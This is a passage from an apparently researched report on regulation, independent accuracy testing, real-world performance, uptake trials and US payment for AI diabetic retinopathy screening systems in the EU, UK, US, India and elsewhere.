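The Commission had proposed a more drastic change in December 2025, as part of a wider revision of the MDR. It wanted to move medical devices to a different section of the Act's list of product laws, so that most high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 not to do this. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, says Parliament had favoured writing the AI requirements into the device rules, but the Council's preference for parallel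 rules prevailed. The association now wants to use the MDR revision to raise its remaining concerns.

The same revision would reword Rule 11. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the Commission wants to match software's class more closely to its clinical risk. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical software will stay in class IIa or above. If that is right, retinopathy systems would still need assessment by a notified body and count as high-risk.

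### Selling a system in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices in the United Kingdom. Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices, so a company with a European certificate doesn't need a second assessment to sell there, although it must register the device with the MHRA. Great Britain's own rules still follow the older EU directive, which is less strict on software than the MDR. Northern Ireland applies the EU's device rules.

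The government plans to change this system. In October 2026 it accepted all 44 recommendations of an independent commission on regulating AI in healthcare (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026). The commission, chaired by an ophthalmologist, concluded that regulators rely too much on a single assessment before sale and should monitor devices for as long as they are in use. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how companies should manage changes to AI devices. In 2027 it will start consulting on how to classify them, which was the commission's first recommendation. It is also working with developers to test ways of monitoring AI devices after sale, through a scheme called the AI Airlock.

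The guidance on changes will probably matter most for retinopathy systems, because companies revise them often. The consultation could matter too if the United Kingdom follows the MDR and moves diagnostic software out of class I.

### Whether the screening programmes should use one

Permission to sell a product doesn't mean that the National Health Service (NHS) will use it for screening. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers and the NHS in all four nations on screening, and it doesn't currently recommend automated grading.

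The UK National Screening Committee first reviewed automated grading in 2021. Its reviewers found evidence that one system, EyeArt version 2.1, was safe and cost-effective, but judged the evidence as a whole too limited to support widespread use. In 2024 the committee received a new proposal for England and commissioned the review published as its *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026).

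The proposal would use software to replace the primary grader, who currently reads every patient's photographs. A second grader currently reads those with signs of disease and a random 10% of those the primary grader found normal, and a third settles disagreements. Images that show proliferative disease or are too poor to grade go straight to a senior grader. Under the proposal, a person would review everything the software flagged or couldn't grade, and 10% of the images it cleared. The software would be autonomous for the other 90% of cleared patients, and people would still decide every referral.

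The amount of work this saves depends on how many healthy people the software flags. If it flags a share *f* of patients and people also check 10% of the rest, the share who need a human reading is

$$f + 0.1(1 - f)$$

About 35% of people screened in England have some visible retinopathy, according to Retinal Physician. Suppose that human graders flag exactly those patients, and the software flags the same patients plus enough healthy ones to reach 50% of everyone screened. The table counts readings per 100 patients and ignores arbitration. Its last row shows an alternative that the committee's reviewers suggested, in which the software filters images before the primary grader sees them.

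| Arrangement | First readings by people | Second readings by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 41.5 | 141.5 |
| Software replaces the primary grader | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Software filters images for the primary grader | 55 | 37 | 92 |

Replacing the primary grader with AI saves the most work overall, but it gives second graders a third more to read, and much of the increase is healthy eyes. Nobody knows how this would affect their judgment. Seeing many false alarms might make them quicker to dismiss a real one. Filtering saves less work, but it keeps the extra false alarms away from the second graders.

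The reviewers selected seven studies from the United Kingdom and similar countries, with 25 comparisons between a product and human graders. The software was at least as sensitive as the graders in 16 comparisons, but it also matched their specificity in only three of those. In the large English evaluation, only three of the eight CE-marked products were as sensitive as the graders for referable disease. A CE mark is therefore weak evidence that a product could do a primary grader's job, so the committee has good reason to compare products with the graders they would replace.

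The best study, which covered 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, used a reference standard that favoured the primary graders. Up to 90% of the images that a primary grader calls normal are not read a second time, so a patient whose disease the grader missed may be recorded as healthy. Software that correctly flagged such a patient would appear to have raised a false alarm. Despite this bias, the reviewers considered the software adequate for moderate to severe disease.

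The reviewers judged that some products met the committee's accuracy criteria, but that the criteria on wider clinical impact and cost-effectiveness were not met. They found no randomised trial comparing a programme that uses software as the primary grader with one that uses only human graders, and no study measuring the effect on patients' sight. The four studies they examined on wider impact came from Spain and the United States and compared clinics before and after they introduced the software. None took place within an organised national or regional programme.

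The reviewers also found no eligible British study of costs, partly because they searched only for work published from 2020 onwards. Retinal Physician cites an evaluation of 20,258 English screening visits, published in 2016, which found that software could replace first-level graders cost-effectively. But products, prices and staffing have changed since then, so the reviewers' request for new analyses is reasonable.

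They concluded that the evidence justifies an in-service evaluation, a trial of the software within the working programme. It would include only products that match human sensitivity, show no bias by age or ethnicity and have the necessary approval. It would measure accuracy at different screening centres and in different groups of patients, the effect on later graders, and costs. As a safety measure, people could initially check more than 10% of the images that the software clears. Monitoring would have to continue after the trial because companies update their products regularly.

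Retinal Physician's review is more positive and concludes that the evidence supports using the software as a first pass before human grading. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since an in-service evaluation would also put software into the programme. Without such an evaluation, it would be hard to get the missing evidence about how graders and software work together over time.

The UK National Screening Committee asked for comments on the review by August 3, 2026 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Its recommendation against automated grading stands until the committee updates it.

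### Scotland, Portugal and Singapore

Scotland has used automated grading since 2011. Its software, iGradingM, sorts photographs into those with no visible retinopathy and those that show any disease or are too poor to grade. Human graders read only the second group, in up to three stages. Scottish clinics take one photograph per eye and use dilating drops only if small pupils spoil the photograph, whereas the other three UK nations take two photographs per eye and always use drops.

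iGradingM is older and simpler than the products in the English evaluation. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists its method as a support vector machine, a classifier that predates modern neural networks. In the one study of it that the National Screening Committee's reviewers prioritised, it was less sensitive than human graders for any retinopathy. That is a strict test, since much of the disease at this level is mild and needs only routine rescreening. Still, it shows that the only automated grader in British screening has a weaker record on sensitivity than several products that England doesn't use.

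Portugal also uses software for primary grading. Its national programme, which began between 2009 and 2011, photographs patients in primary care. Ophthalmologists originally read the images remotely, but according to Babić and colleagues, they became a bottleneck as the number of patients grew.

Singapore was among the first countries to use AI to sort patients on a large scale. It has deployed SELENA+ nationally alongside human graders. An economic model cited by Retinal Physician estimated that this semi-automated approach would cut screening costs by 20%. *Advances in Structural and Functional Retinal Imaging and Biomarkers* lists SELENA+ as available in Singapore and the EU, and VUNO's system in South Korea, Singapore and the EU.

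In all three national programmes, as in the English proposal, software works inside a service that already invites patients, stores their images and employs graders. The American systems mostly serve clinics without such a service, so the software's result goes directly to the patient and the primary care clinic. Regulation differs partly because the FDA has to judge whether a product is safe without a grader checking its results, while a national programme can limit the harm from false alarms by having people check them. Neither arrangement catches all the cases that the software wrongly clears.

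### How the routes compare

| Route | Who decides | Evidence required | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, permission to sell | The FDA | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under expected conditions, and variation between operators and cameras; no fixed minimum | A summary of each decision, with the main trial results |
| EU, permission to sell | A notified body that the company chooses, or the company itself for class I | A clinical evaluation, with no design or minimum specific to retinal software | Registration and certificate details; no required performance summary for class IIa |
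| Great Britain, permission to sell | Usually whoever granted the CE mark; the MHRA registers and oversees devices | The same as for the CE mark | Registration details |
| UK, use in national screening | Ministers and the NHS, on the National Screening Committee's advice | Accuracy compared with human graders, fairness between groups, clinical impact and cost | The full evidence review, open to public comment |

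EyeArt has a CE mark and FDA clearance, and researchers tested it in England on 30,000 consecutive patients at three screening centers. Its latest version was one of the three products that matched human graders' sensitivity in the north-east London evaluation. Human graders in the English programme still read every patient's photographs.

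## Do they stay accurate outside the trials that led to clearance?

The systems mostly stay accurate at detecting severe retinopathy. In the largest independent test, eight products each found at least 95% of the patients with proliferative disease. They were much less consistent with milder disease, and they flagged between 4% and 61% of healthy people, depending on the product. Most of this evidence comes from England and India, and little of it covers the products that American clinics use.

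### Eight products on the same English records

In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested the products on records from the screening programme in north-east London. They had no commercial interest in any of the products. They invited 25 companies to submit software within 15 months, and eight took part. The software analysed 1.2 million photographs from 202,886 screening visits in 2021 and 2022. The companies never saw the human grades, and none had trained its software on the photographs.

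English graders treat a patient as referable at ETDRS level 43 or above, or if the photographs show disease at the macula. A patient at level 35 with a healthy macula would therefore count as a case in the American trials but not under the English definition. A product's result counted as positive if the product found any retinopathy or couldn't assess the photographs. The first four columns of figures give each product's sensitivity, and the last gives the share of patients with no visible disease that the product flagged.

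| Product | All referable disease | Level 20 to 35 with macular disease | Level 43 to 53 | Proliferative | Flagged without visible disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 61.4% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 50.6% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 13.2% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 38.9% |
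| Remidio | 87.0% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 4.3% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% |

Some of these differences come from where each company set its threshold. NEC's product flags almost everyone with disease but also most people without it, while MONA's flags few people without disease but misses more people who have it. Thresholds don't explain the difference between DRISTi and OphtAI. DRISTi found less referable disease and flagged about three times as many healthy people, so it was worse at telling the two groups apart.

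Most of the missed cases were patients with mild retinopathy and macular disease, who made up 76% of all referable cases. Retmarker missed about 4,000 referable cases, about 3,800 of them in this group. Few of the missed patients needed treatment quickly. Among 18,887 visits by patients with referable disease and good vision, each product cleared 5 to 24 patients whom the programme referred urgently to a hospital and 6 to 56 whom it referred less urgently. Most of the rest had repeat photographs at a local clinic within six months.

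The products also differed in how they handled photographs that human graders couldn't read, which came from 5,622 visits. The published sensitivities, calculated with and without these visits, imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of them and MONA only about 36%. MONA may have read some photographs that the graders couldn't, but it may also have missed disease hidden by a cataract and given those patients a false all-clear.

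Adding a simple vision test catches some of the cases the software misses. When Rudnicka and colleagues also counted anyone whose vision was 6/12 (20/40) or worse as positive, the lowest sensitivity among the eight products rose from 84% to 87%. This also gave graders more work, since the lowest share of patients flagged by any product rose from 23% to 35%.

### Results by ethnicity, age and sex

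About 32% of the patients were White, 17% Black and 39% south Asian, which allowed much more reliable comparisons between groups than the American trials did. Each product's sensitivity for disease at level 43 or above typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. Rudnicka and colleagues found no systematic bias by ethnicity, sex or level of deprivation.

The gaps were larger for all referable disease. DRISTi's sensitivity was 91.0% in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients, and Retmarker's was 87.6% and 80.3%. Among patients without referable disease, both products also flagged a larger share of White patients than Black patients. For DRISTi, the shares were 54.4% and 37.8%. The higher sensitivity and more frequent false alarms suggest that White patients' images tended to score higher while the threshold stayed the same. Scores can shift in a similar way when a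 clinic changes its camera. Differences in the background color of the retina are a possible cause of the shift between groups.

EyeArt was almost equally sensitive in every ethnic group, but it flagged 48.1% of Black patients without referable disease, compared with 35.8% of White patients. In England, these false positives would mean more work for human graders. In an American clinic, where a positive result leads directly to a referral, they could mean more unnecessary appointments for Black patients.

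Age made a bigger difference for several products. MONA detected 90.2% of referable disease in people under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over, while EyeArt's sensitivity fell only from 99.2% to 97.5%. Older people more often have cataracts and small pupils, which also make photographs harder for human graders to read.

### Why an earlier American comparison looked worse

An older study, *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021), found much worse performance. It tested seven algorithms on photographs of 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta, taken between 2006 and 2018. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the companies have had years to revise their software, but they still show how much the design of a test affects the outcome.

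The Veterans Health Administration refers patients with any retinopathy, even a single microaneurysm, and the study also counted unreadable photographs as cases. Of the 8,465 visits that counted as cases, 3,861 had unreadable photographs, 3,321 involved only mild retinopathy, and 1,283 (15%) involved moderate or worse retinopathy. The headline sensitivities therefore mostly measure how often the software recognised unreadable photographs and mild disease. If the English study had counted any retinopathy as disease, its eight products would have had sensitivities of about 59% to 97%, even with unreadable photographs excluded.

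Image quality was also worse in Seattle, where clinics didn't routinely use dilating drops and 16.2% of visits produced unreadable photographs. The figure was 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff had extensive training, dilated every patient's pupils and retook poor pictures. All the English patients had drops too. The Atlanta and Seattle populations had similar amounts of disease when unreadable photographs are excluded, 12.3% and 13.7%. Lee and colleagues suggest that positive results were less reliable in Atlanta partly because fewer people there had the disease, but the percentages they compare, 14.8% and 30.0%, include unreadable photographs.

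Three experts regraded photographs from 735 visits, and a retina specialist settled their disagreements. One algorithm found only 74.4% of the proliferative cases with readable photographs (32 of 43, inferred from the paper's statistics). The readers who had originally graded the veterans' photographs missed none of these cases. Missing a quarter of the patients at the highest risk of losing their sight is a serious failure under any definition of disease. No product in the English comparison did nearly as badly.

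### Google's system in Thailand and India

Google's system, ARDA, did well on stored photographs from Thailand's screening programme but was harder to use live in clinics. It rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality, according to Retinal Physician. Poor lighting, weak internet connections and disrupted routines also caused problems. On the photographs it accepted, ARDA was about as accurate as retina specialists, with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening disease in a study of 7,651 patients.

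India provides the best evidence about long-term use. The Aravind eye hospitals in Tamil Nadu have used ARDA to screen more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 of them, screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. Three US ophthalmologists graded each photograph. ARDA had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe or proliferative retinopathy. It graded the other four patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy as having moderate disease, which was still enough for a referral. It failed to refer 3.7% of people with sight-threatening disease, which includes macular edema.

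These figures are probably too favorable. Several of the researchers work for Google, and the study included only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which removed some of the most difficult cases. The graders also saw the same flat photographs as the software and judged macular edema from exudates, so failing to detect edema without exudates did not count as a miss.

Unreadable photographs remain a problem. ARDA rejected 20.9% of the photographs in the sample, although staff took up to three per eye and used drops if all of them failed. The ophthalmologists considered only 13.1% unreadable. Among people over 60, ARDA rejected 32.5%. Google set a strict quality threshold to protect diagnostic accuracy, and clinics refer everyone whose photograph fails it. This is safe for patients who attend the referral, but it sends many healthy older people to hospitals with few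 specialists.

ARDA's use is likely to grow. Google has licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand that aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years.

### What happens in ordinary clinics

Testing a product locally before buying it can prevent expensive mistakes. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, invited five companies to test their algorithms with a low-cost camera in northern India. One declined, and another, whose algorithm the FDA had authorised, left after an interim analysis showed low specificity. In 250 people, the remaining three algorithms' specificity for any retinopathy ranged from 14% to 96%. The least specific algorithm flagged 89% of eyes, although only 27% had retinopathy.

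The researchers chose the algorithm with the best overall accuracy, which had 68% sensitivity and 96% specificity. After its maker spent four months improving it, a community health center used it to screen 343 patients. The algorithm detected 78.9% of eyes with referable disease but only 26.5% of those with macular edema. The paper reports 99.6% sensitivity for any retinopathy, but this can't be right, because the algorithm flagged 124 eyes and the graders found disease in 189. The paper appears to have swapped sensitivity and specificity, and the true sensitivity was probably about 65%.

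Graders considered 50 eyes unreadable, 21 of which had cataracts, but the software's quality check accepted 46 of the 50. A clinic that looked only at the software's rejection rate, which was below 1%, would have thought its photographs were excellent.

There is much less evidence from American primary care. Ahmed (2026), in *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, reviewed 30 studies published since 2016. Most reported sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 80%. Only a few came from the United States, including Eyenuk's own trial and the veterans' comparison. Ahmed concludes that products are not interchangeable and that few studies followed patients long enough to measure effects on their sight. One person selected and assessed all 30 studies, so the review is more useful as a guide to the literature than as proof of accuracy.

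In EyeArt's trial, the software couldn't grade about one eye in eight without dilating drops, and most of those became readable with them. The difference between Seattle and Atlanta suggests that drops also help in routine care, although Atlanta's training and retakes must have helped too. An American clinic that never uses drops will probably get no result for roughly one patient in six to eight, and for a larger share of older patients.

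Other American clinics keep a specialist involved. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.5% sensitivity and 98.2% specificity for a Stanford service in which specialists reread the software's results. These figures describe the software and specialists together, so they don't show how accurate the software is alone.

### Why accuracy falls

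A change of camera can greatly reduce accuracy if the developers never trained the software on similar images. Zeiss sells an algorithm that the Singapore Eye Research Institute developed using photographs of dilated eyes. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System Developed on Mydriatic Retinal* tested it on 11,199 people in India, using photographs that field workers took with a handheld camera and without drops. The algorithm found only 62.7% of eyes with referable disease, and fewer than a third of the eyes it flagged actually had it. The team in India that trained an algorithm on handheld photographs reached 93.9% sensitivity. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of that training, because the team's test images came from the same project as its training images, but the gap is still large.

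Accuracy also depends on the operator. At the health center in northern India, agreement between the algorithm and the graders on retinopathy rose steadily over four and a half months, from a kappa of 0 to 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Duggal and colleagues think this was mainly because the optometrist learned to take better photographs. A system may therefore be least accurate in a clinic's first few months of using it.

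As in the companies' own trials, sensitivity depends on the mix of disease. MONA detected 79.9% of cases with mild retinopathy and macular disease, and about 98% of those at level 43 or above. In north-east London, 76% of cases were in the milder group, and MONA's overall sensitivity was 84%. If only half the cases had been in that group, the same detection rates would have given a sensitivity of 89%.

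A weaker reference standard can raise or lower the software's measured accuracy. The English graders worked from the same photographs as the software, so edema that neither could see didn't count as a miss. The graders also overlooked some disease that the software caught, which made those correct results look like false alarms. Kim and colleagues cite research in which the same result counted as right or wrong depending on which expert graded the image.

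Screening programmes also include people outside the American indications for use. The English records cover patients from the age of 12 and include people already known to have retinopathy, whereas the FDA has cleared EyeArt only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with more than mild retinopathy. These results therefore can't show exactly how EyeArt would perform in the patients for whom it is cleared, though they do show what could happen if a clinic used it outside those limits.

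Babić and colleagues report that systems in routine use have generally kept their high sensitivity for referable disease but tend to be less specific than in validation studies. They attribute this to differences in image quality, patients and disease severity. In American clinics, the most visible effect would be more unnecessary referrals.

### What a missed case costs

Annual screening gives the software another chance to find a case it missed. If a system misses 13% of cases and its mistakes are independent from year to year, it will miss only 1.7% of them twice in a row. But some mistakes are likely to recur. The damage may lie outside the photograph, or edema may leave no exudates. Suppose the system can never detect a share *a* of cases and finds each of the others with probability *r* at every screening. If the disease doesn't change, the share still missed after *n* screenings is

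$$a + (1 - a)(1 - r)^n$$

If *a* is 5% and the system misses 13% at the first screening, it will still have missed 5.7% after the second and 5.1% after the third. Further screenings help very little. In reality, the disease often progresses and becomes easier to find, but by then it may have done more harm.

A Thai study of two consecutive screenings is consistent with this. In the figures Brant and colleagues collected, Google's system had 95.0% sensitivity for sight-threatening disease at the first screening and 90.1% at the second. The cases left after a first screening may be harder to detect, but chance or a different mix of patients could also explain the drop.

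The harm from a missed case also depends on when the patient is next screened. Since October 2023, England has invited people back after two years instead of one if their last two results showed no retinopathy. If England adopted automated grading, a patient whom the software wrongly cleared twice could wait two years for the next test. In the United States, the larger danger is that a wrongly cleared patient doesn't return, since a third to a half of Americans with diabetes miss the yearly examination.

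### What a single human grader misses

Human graders miss disease too. Across two London programmes, first graders classified 96.4% of 5,773 cases of active proliferative disease as referable. The rate fell from 99.4% in patients under 30 to 91.7% in those aged 75 or over. Rudnicka and colleagues also cite earlier research in which graders missed 11% of mild retinopathy and 2% to 4% of referable disease.

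A first grader who underestimates the severity of disease doesn't necessarily put the patient at risk, because a second grader also reads the photographs in which the first found disease. In north-east London, first graders classified 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable but noticed at least some disease in 98.4%, so only 1.6% could have left the system with a clear result. The true share of missed cases may be higher, since nobody rereads most photographs that first graders call normal.

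In the English comparison, Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products did at least as well as first graders at finding disease at level 43 or above, comparing the software with the graders' 95.8%. But the software gets credit for finding any disease, so the fairer comparison is 98.4%, the rate at which graders noticed any disease. Only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceeded that rate for proliferative disease. For levels 43 to 53, the graders noticed disease in 99.4% of cases, and only NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup AI did better.

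The quality of human grading also varies between countries. The veterans' readers found every case of moderate or worse disease in the regraded sample, while graders in Thailand's national programme found only 74% of referable cases. The same software could therefore improve screening in one programme and worsen it in another.

### What a regulator or buyer would see

The FDA's summaries give clinics the results of the companies' trials, not of these later comparisons. The results from England are free to read and name every product, but EyeArt is the only one of the eight cleared in the US, and the version tested, 3.0.0, is newer than any EyeArt version on the list of American clearances. Digital Diagnostics and iHealthScreen were invited but didn't take part.

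The veterans' comparison is less useful to a buyer because Lee and colleagues agreed not to reveal which company made each algorithm. Even with this protection, only five of the 23 companies they invited took part, and IDx and AEYE Health were among those that didn't. Eyenuk did, but readers can't tell which results were its own, or who made the algorithm that missed a quarter of the proliferative cases. Duggal and colleagues also don't name the FDA-authorised algorithm that left their study.

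None of these three comparisons therefore reports results by name for LumineticsCore, AEYE-DS or iPredict-DR. Companies may have declined to take part for practical reasons, such as the work of adapting their software. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some may have feared poor results. If so, the products that took part probably perform better than the market as a whole.

Routine monitoring is much stronger for human graders than for software. The English programme regularly tests its graders on sets of images, rechecks some of their work and publishes quarterly figures on its performance. Babić and colleagues say that most commercial AI systems have no comparable monitoring in European screening populations. American rules don't require such monitoring, and the EU's safety reports aren't public.

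Google's checks at Aravind are an exception. Each quarter, experts grade a random sample of about 400 photographs from all users of the system. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large published check of an authorised eye-disease system after deployment. They recommend that other companies publish similar data, though they acknowledge that this is costly.

Even this system would be slow to detect a small decline. At the rates found in India, 400 photographs would include about 13 readable cases of severe or proliferative disease. If sensitivity fell from 97% to 90%, expected misses per quarter would rise from about 0.4 to 1.3, a change hard to distinguish from chance. A sudden rise in false alarms would be much easier to see, because most of the sample has no disease.

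A clinic can easily track how many patients its system flags or rejects for each camera and operator. A sudden change could reveal a dirty lens or a new employee who needs more training. But to find missed cases, someone has to reread a sample of the photographs that the software cleared, and many clinics buy an autonomous system because they have nobody who can do that.

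## Do they get more people examined and treated, and how widely are they used?

An accurate test protects sight only if patients take it, see a specialist after a positive result and get treatment in time. Randomised trials show that autonomous systems help with the first two steps, but none followed patients long enough to measure vision loss. Few American clinics use the systems, although insurers have paid for the test since 2021.

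### Getting people examined

The strongest evidence on screening completion comes from ACCESS, a trial at an American diabetes center for children, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024). The trial randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21, none of whom had had an eye examination in the previous six months, to two groups. Staff tested one group with IDx-DR during an ordinary diabetes visit. They referred the other group to an eye care provider and used a script to explain why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the second.

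The 100% figure is partly due to the trial's design, because patients who had agreed to join only had to sit at a camera before going home. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the software from that of having a camera in the clinic. If staff had photographed the same patients and sent the images to a remote reader, nearly everyone would probably also have completed an examination. Wolf and colleagues considered using remote reading as the control but chose referral because it is the standard of care.

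Some participants already knew the system from an earlier study, and one of the researchers, Abràmoff, is affiliated with its maker. The FDA has authorised IDx-DR only for people aged 22 and over, so the study tested it outside its authorised use.

For adults, Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, describes a programme at Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Boston, but the report has no comparison group. The health system used grant money to install AI cameras in 20 clinics over three years. The clinics have carried out just over 4,000 examinations, and 18% were positive. Only 72% of examinations produced a result, compared with 96% in the IDx-DR trial, so more than a quarter of the Boston patients still needed a conventional examination.

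### From a positive result to a specialist

In ACCESS, IDx-DR flagged 25 of the 81 patients, and 16 of the 25 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, but the flagged patients had just heard that they might have eye disease, while the control group had only heard that they were due for a check.

Almost the same number of patients saw an eye care provider in the AI group (16) and the control group (18). All 16 in the AI group had a positive result, while none of the 18 in the control group was found to have the disease.

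Many of the positive results were wrong, however. A retina specialist who reviewed the software's photographs estimated its specificity at 78.9% and its sensitivity at 100%, which implies that only about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease. If those 10 were as likely to attend as the other flagged patients, three or four of the nine who did not attend had the disease.

A fairer comparison is the share of all young people with the disease who reach an eye care provider. An earlier study by the same group found a sensitivity of 85.7% in young people. Multiplying the share examined, the sensitivity and the share who attended gives

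$$1.00 \times 0.857 \times 0.64 \approx 0.55$$

for the AI group, against about 0.22 for the control group. The estimate is rough because it depends on 25 referrals, but the gain is large.

The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda tested whether patients are more likely to attend a referral if they get their screening result immediately. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, the software screened 827 people and flagged 275. The researchers told half of these patients their result on the spot. The others heard three to five days later, by text message and phone, after a human had graded the photographs. Within a year, 51.5% of the first group and 39.6% of the second had attended their referral, and the first group also went sooner.

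The software had flagged everyone in both groups, so this comparison is much fairer than the one in ACCESS. But the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and would not have been if one fewer patient in the immediate group had attended. Nearly half of the patients who got an immediate result never attended.

*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes the design of a larger trial with 2,364 participants. One group gets a result and counselling at the screening visit, and the other gets them by phone, typically two to four weeks later. The main outcome counts only people who truly have referable disease, so attendance after false positives can't inflate it.

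*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies of attendance, including ACCESS and RAIDERS.

| Study setting | What the comparison group got | Attended, AI group | Attended, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, young people (ACCESS) | Routine referral without screening | 64% | 22% |
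| United States, primary care | Routine referral without screening, in earlier patients | 55% | 19% |
| United States, remote screening programme | Remote human grading | 36% | 12% |
| Rwanda (RAIDERS) | AI screening, with the result 3 to 5 days later | 51% | 40% |
| China | Human grading | 78% | 58% |
| Thailand | Grading by nurses | 89% | 71% or 77% |

On average, patients in the AI groups were 1.89 times as likely to attend (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), which is about one extra attendance for every four patients referred. Leigh and colleagues rate the evidence as low certainty because the results vary so much between studies. They also give two different figures for the Thai comparison group, and with the higher one the difference could easily be due to chance.

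The average combines two kinds of comparison. The gains were 37 and 42 percentage points in the two studies where the comparison group had only a routine referral, and between 12 and 24 points where people had graded the photographs. Several programmes also added help besides image analysis. The American primary care clinic phoned patients to schedule appointments, the Thai programme sent text reminders, and the Chinese one gave patients treatment advice generated with a language model. RAIDERS is the only one of the six that isolates the effect of a quick result, which was about 12 points. A human grader who read the photographs while the patient waited could presumably achieve the same, but few programmes can afford one.

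### Do specialists get more done?

In countries with few eye specialists, sparing healthy patients a specialist appointment could matter as much as finding sick ones. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, at an eye clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists. They randomised 105 clinic days instead of individual patients. Eligible patients with diabetes took the AI test on all of these days, but the clinic acted on the results only on the 51 intervention days, when patients who tested negative went home without seeing a specialist.

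The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on intervention days and 1.14 on control days, an increase of 40%. The whole gain came from the 331 patients whom the software cleared on its own. The specialists saw 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day (858 in 763 hours on intervention days and 920 in 819 hours on control days).

Clearing 331 people without a specialist is a gain in capacity, but it did not lead to more treatment during the trial. The clinic scheduled 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease per day with the software and 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0% against a human grader, which implies that about six of the 331 people cleared had disease that needed a referral.

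Abramoff and colleagues chose a clinic with far more patients than it could see, so someone was always waiting to take a free place. An American practice with booked appointments would gain only if it filled the empty slots. The trial involved a single health system, and some of the people who ran it are employed by or affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, the test's maker.

### Why nobody has shown an effect on sight

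In *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of published studies, Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026) note that evaluations of these systems mainly measure accuracy and screening efficiency, not whether patients keep their vision. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers found no evidence on whether automated grading helps patients keep their vision.

A trial that measured vision would have to be very large. If 1% of patients would lose useful vision within five years under ordinary care, and the new test halved that to 0.5%, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 people in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ACCESS followed 164 participants for six months.

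The evidence that autonomous screening saves sight is therefore indirect. It combines the attendance trials with older trials showing that treatment prevents severe vision loss. Combining them is reasonable, since nothing suggests that treatment works less well for patients whose disease was found by software. But the size of the benefit is unknown and depends heavily on how many flagged patients see a specialist.

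### How American clinics get paid

Clinics bill for the test under code 92229 in Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the American Medical Association's list of medical services, which insurers use for payment. The code, which took effect in January 2021, covers retinal imaging with an automated result at the point of care, whichever company's system the clinic uses.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme, at first let its regional contractors set the price for AI screening. Several chose $54.51, but the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio declined to, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*. Medicare usually bases prices on costs such as staff time and equipment, and this method had no good way to count software that does the main work. For 2022, Medicare instead used the price of another eye care code.

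*Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a resulting national rate of $45.36, and Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* gives $45.75 for 2023. Medicare revises its rates every year, so a clinic planning a purchase needs the current fee schedule.

Private insurers pay about 2.8 times Medicare's rate, or roughly $128, according to an estimate cited in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024). Wu and colleagues based that estimate on the prices paid by one insurer, Anthem, in California and New York, so other insurers may pay much less.

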